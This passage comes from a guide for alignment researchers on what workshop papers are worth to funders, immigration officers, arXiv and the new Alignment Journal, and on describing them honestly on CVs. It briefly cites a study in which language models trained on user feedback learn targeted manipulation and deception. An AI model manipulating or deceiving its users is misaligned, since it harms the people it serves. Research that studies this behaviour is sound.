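Organisations that apply for grants seem to expect funders to care about peer review, as Apart Research did in its 2023 application. Two funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have since paid to start the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal, so they presumably thought that workshops and forums weren't enough. This evidence is indirect, and no large employer or funder in the field seems to have published figures on how applicants with workshop papers fare.

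### Immigration officers

Immigration officers are the audience least likely to know what a workshop is, and they may have to rely mostly on an applicant's description of a paper. In the United States, applicants for an "extraordinary ability" green card have long had to show a major international award or at least three of ten kinds of evidence, one of which is authorship of scholarly articles in professional or major trade publications or other major media. The O-1A work visa uses a similar list.

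Official guidance has treated published presentations at nationally or internationally recognised conferences as an example of such articles. An archival paper from BlackboxNLP fits this fairly well. A non-archival paper is harder to classify, because the conference is famous but has not published the paper in its proceedings. An applicant can argue that OpenReview published it, but an officer can reasonably disagree. If an applicant meets three criteria, the officer then decides whether the whole record shows sustained acclaim. A few workshop papers with little influence would be weak evidence of that.

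Workshops might help more with another of the ten criteria, judging other people's work. The guidance has given reviewing papers for scholarly conferences as an example, and safety workshops need a lot of reviewers. Applicants have to show that they actually did the reviews, so it helps to keep the confirmation emails.

Describing a workshop paper as "published at NeurIPS" might only embarrass someone in a job interview, but it is much more dangerous in a US immigration petition. An officer could regard it as a misrepresentation, and wilfully misrepresenting a material fact can bar a person from the United States.

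### arXiv's rules on surveys and position papers

For many non-archival papers, the version most people read is on arXiv, a free preprint server. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't peer-review them.

In October 2025, arXiv tightened its rules for computer-science review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers. It now considers them only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Workshop review is generally not enough, according to an arXiv statement that a commenter quotes in a forum thread started by dw64 (2025).

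arXiv's policy is the clearest official judgement on workshop review that affects alignment researchers, but its scope is narrow. A fellow can still post an experimental paper there without any acceptance. A position paper on AI governance accepted at SoLaR, which welcomed such papers, would generally need acceptance elsewhere before arXiv would take it.

arXiv justified the rule by pointing to the amount of AI-generated text in these categories, but gave no figures. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the claim with two detection methods. AI-generated text was more common among review papers, as arXiv had said, but there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds. Both can be true because there are far more ordinary papers. If 30 of 100 surveys were AI-generated and so were 180 of 1,800 other papers, the surveys would have three times the rate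 and the other papers six times the number. A rule aimed at surveys would then miss most of the problem.

The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Antoniak estimates that Computers & Society, where a lot of governance work belongs, could lose half its papers. Authors at rich universities have alternatives, such as the Stanford Libraries repository, which immediately gives a Stanford author's survey or position paper a permanent identifier. Unaffiliated authors have to find a public repository that will take the paper and hope that people look there.

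Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically declines very short work, posters, proposals for future research and undergraduate research. Some of the "tiny papers" that ICLR encourages its workshops to accept could count as very short work.

### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They reached 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

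A submitter can also have no more than three submissions active at once. The rule for revised versions of existing papers is looser, allowing one a week after the fifth version. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter, not to every author, so large collaborations can take turns. A team of four could submit eight papers in a month.

Most newcomers have one paper and will never reach the limit. However, rejected submissions count towards it, according to Avasthi (2026). If arXiv declines a three-page paper as too short, its author has used half the month's allowance.

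An arXiv rule from January 2026 probably matters more to independent researchers. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable academic or research institution was enough, so newcomers at universities have lost their advantage over people without one. A fellow can ask a mentor for an endorsement. For someone working alone, a conversation at a workshop poster may be one of the better ways to meet an endorser.

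### What the Alignment Journal will take

The Alignment Journal, launched in 2026, gives alignment researchers a dedicated archival venue. It began with eight senior editors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped organise the 2017 workshop on aligned AI. At first it took submissions only by invitation, and it planned to open to everyone in October.

Authors can submit research they have already presented at a workshop only if they have developed it further. They must cite the earlier paper, tell the editors about it and explain what has changed. New theoretical results, an entirely new application area or significant new analysis may be enough, but adding omitted proofs, background material or minor variations on the experiments is not. The reviewers decide whether the difference is large enough.

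The rule covers work "published in a more limited form at workshops or conferences", but most machine-learning workshops tell authors that their papers don't count as published, so it is slightly unclear how the rule applies to these non-archival papers. An author who presented a complete nine-page paper at such a workshop might expect to submit it unchanged, as they could to most conferences. It is safer to disclose the workshop paper and ask the editors before spending months on an extension.

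The larger obstacle for most workshop authors is the journal's scope. It wants claims whose importance would survive the deletion of any particular model, dataset or benchmark, such as a theorem, an impossibility result or a precise conceptual argument. Experiments are welcome if they test a claim of this kind, and the journal also invites rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems. Editors will normally reject the following without review:

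- interpretability findings about a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques that authors justify mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- research agendas, position essays and surveys without enough substance of their own

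For now the journal is also unlikely to review work on governance, societal impacts, human–AI interaction or security engineering. Much of what independent researchers present at workshops is on one of these lists. The table shows roughly how some of the workshop papers in earlier sections would fit the journal's scope, ignoring the rule on prior publication.

| Workshop paper | Likely fit | Reason |
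| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-modification by imperfectly rational agents (SafeAI 2021) | Good | Proves a bound that holds for no particular system |
| When truth-telling wins in AI debate (SafeAI 2020) | Good | Offers a formal framework |
| Chatbots that learn to manipulate users (SoLaR 2024) | Uncertain | Studies misalignment empirically, which the journal wants for frontier systems |
| The name-completing circuit in GPT-2 (ML Safety Workshop 2022) | Poor | Mainly reports what the team found in one model |
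| BatchTopK (a NeurIPS 2024 workshop) | Poor | Offers a method and judges it mainly by performance |

The two poor fits include some of the most influential papers in the group, so a paper can be important and still fall outside the journal's scope. Because of that scope, the journal can't replace workshops for most fellows. For example, the imagined fellow found that suppressing a few features makes one model less sycophantic. Repeating the experiment on three more models would probably still fall outside the scope and fail the test for new material. A theorem about when suppressing features can't remove a behaviour would have a much better chance.

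The journal also requires a public preprint under the authors' names, on arXiv or one of four other servers. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept, so arXiv's rule on surveys needn't prevent an author from submitting a survey with a strong synthesis.

### Is a workshop paper a useful signal?

Apart Research evidently thinks workshop papers count, since it includes them among its fellows' peer-reviewed publications. An acceptance means that someone other than the author and the mentor has judged the work, and a newcomer can get that judgement within months. But many people submit for reasons other than credibility. Jagielski's *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?* mentions early feedback, reaching a specific community and an excuse to go to a conference. Organisers can serve all three purposes while accepting most submissions.

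How much an acceptance should change a reader's opinion of a paper depends on how much more often the workshop accepts strong papers than weak ones. As an invented example, suppose that half of all submissions are strong, and that a workshop accepts 80% of the strong ones and 50% of the weak ones. It then accepts 65% overall, the same as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did in 2024, and 62% of its accepted papers are strong (0.40 / 0.65). Acceptance therefore raises the probability that a paper is strong from 50% to 62%, a modest increase. If a main conference with the same mix of submissions accepts 40% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones, or 25% overall, then 80% of its accepted papers are strong.

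AI-written papers and reviews probably weaken the signal further. Antoniak cites fully AI-written papers that scored well enough to get into a workshop, so an acceptance no longer guarantees that the author can write a paper, let alone do the research. An acceptance still helps someone with no track record more than it helps an established researcher, because readers have less other evidence of a newcomer's ability.

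CSRankings, by contrast, lists only conferences of roughly equal selectivity and impact, so as not to encourage researchers to aim for easier ones. The same reasoning applies to CVs. If readers gave workshop and main-conference papers equal credit, researchers would have an incentive to write three workshop papers instead of one thorough study.

That is a good argument for separating the two kinds of paper, but a much weaker one for leaving workshop papers out. Separate headings on a CV remove most of the incentive and still let readers see that the work exists. If workshop papers counted for nothing, BatchTopK would also get no credit, even though other researchers have widely used its method.

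A third group would pay less attention to venues. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel worries that as the number of papers grows, the signal from publication may disappear, leaving people able to judge a paper's impact reliably only in retrospect. Raffel thinks a year or so may be long enough to wait, and suggests a conference of invited talks by people whose recent work has proved important. Some papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 went on to collect thousands of citations, which supports the idea that early verdicts are unreliable.

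But a year is too long for someone applying for a job this winter. Nominations could also favour people the committee already knows, whereas double-blind review gives an unknown author some protection. Readers who want to judge the work for themselves can no longer rely much on how well it reads. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that polished prose used to be evidence of months of effort and now takes none. Kostakos proposes replacing the paper with a 1,500-word brief and an unlimited appendix that machines can verify. People would judge whether the project was worth pursuing, and AI models would check the experimental record. An independent researcher can already adopt part of this by releasing code, data and logs with a short explanation, which would give a careful employer far better evidence than the name of a workshop.

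Avasthi, writing about science in general, argues for publishing without waiting for gatekeepers. AI tools let some researchers go from question to result in days, Avasthi says, but arXiv's limit ties the pace of the scientific record to how much time volunteer moderators have. Many alignment researchers already avoid this wait by posting on LessWrong. Forum posts also get public criticism, which workshop papers usually don't. Daniel Filan's objections to the Center for AI Safety's estimate of its own workshop appeared under the post with the analysts' replies, where anyone can still read them. If a workshop reviewer had made the same points, probably only the authors and organisers would have seen them.

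But nobody has to review a forum post. Filan happened to read that one closely, while other posts get a few upvotes and no scrutiny. Posts and preprints also add little to an author's credibility with audiences that count formal publications. Non-archival workshops generally let authors post the same work online, so most don't have to choose. For a good result, doing both is usually better than doing only one.

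### Describing a workshop paper accurately

The most common misleading description of a workshop paper is "accepted at NeurIPS". Most readers will take this to mean the main conference, not a workshop held there. Experts may notice the difference when they look the paper up, but admissions staff, donors and immigration officers often won't.

"NeurIPS spotlight" is worse, because the main conference awards spotlights too. Williams and Carroll's paper on manipulation shows how to avoid both problems:

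"Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback" (Williams, M., Carroll, M., et al., 2024) was a non-archival spotlight paper at the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop at NeurIPS 2024.

The paper later appeared at ICLR's main conference under a different title, so listing both versions separately on a CV would make one piece of research look like two. The author should list the ICLR version as the main entry and add "earlier version at the SoLaR workshop, NeurIPS 2024". Jagielski says the conference version of someone else's paper is always safe to cite, but usually prefers to read the arXiv version because authors tend to keep it up to date.

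| Misleading | Accurate |
| --- | --- |
| "Published at ICML 2026" | "Workshop paper, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 (non-archival)" |
| "NeurIPS 2024 spotlight" | "Spotlight at the SoLaR workshop, NeurIPS 2024" |
| "Accepted at a venue with a 25% acceptance rate", for a virtual poster | "Accepted as a virtual poster" |
| "Our fellows had ten papers at NeurIPS" | "Our fellows had two main-conference papers and eight workshop papers at NeurIPS" |

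A researcher with an archival workshop paper should name the proceedings, because they distinguish it from other workshop papers. An acceptance rate is best left out unless the researcher can say which papers it includes, because the 2026 interpretability workshop's rate varies so much with the definition.

A CV can list workshop papers under their own heading, between conference papers and preprints. An early-career researcher loses very little by doing this, because readers who value workshop papers will still find them and other readers will have no reason to doubt the rest of the entries.
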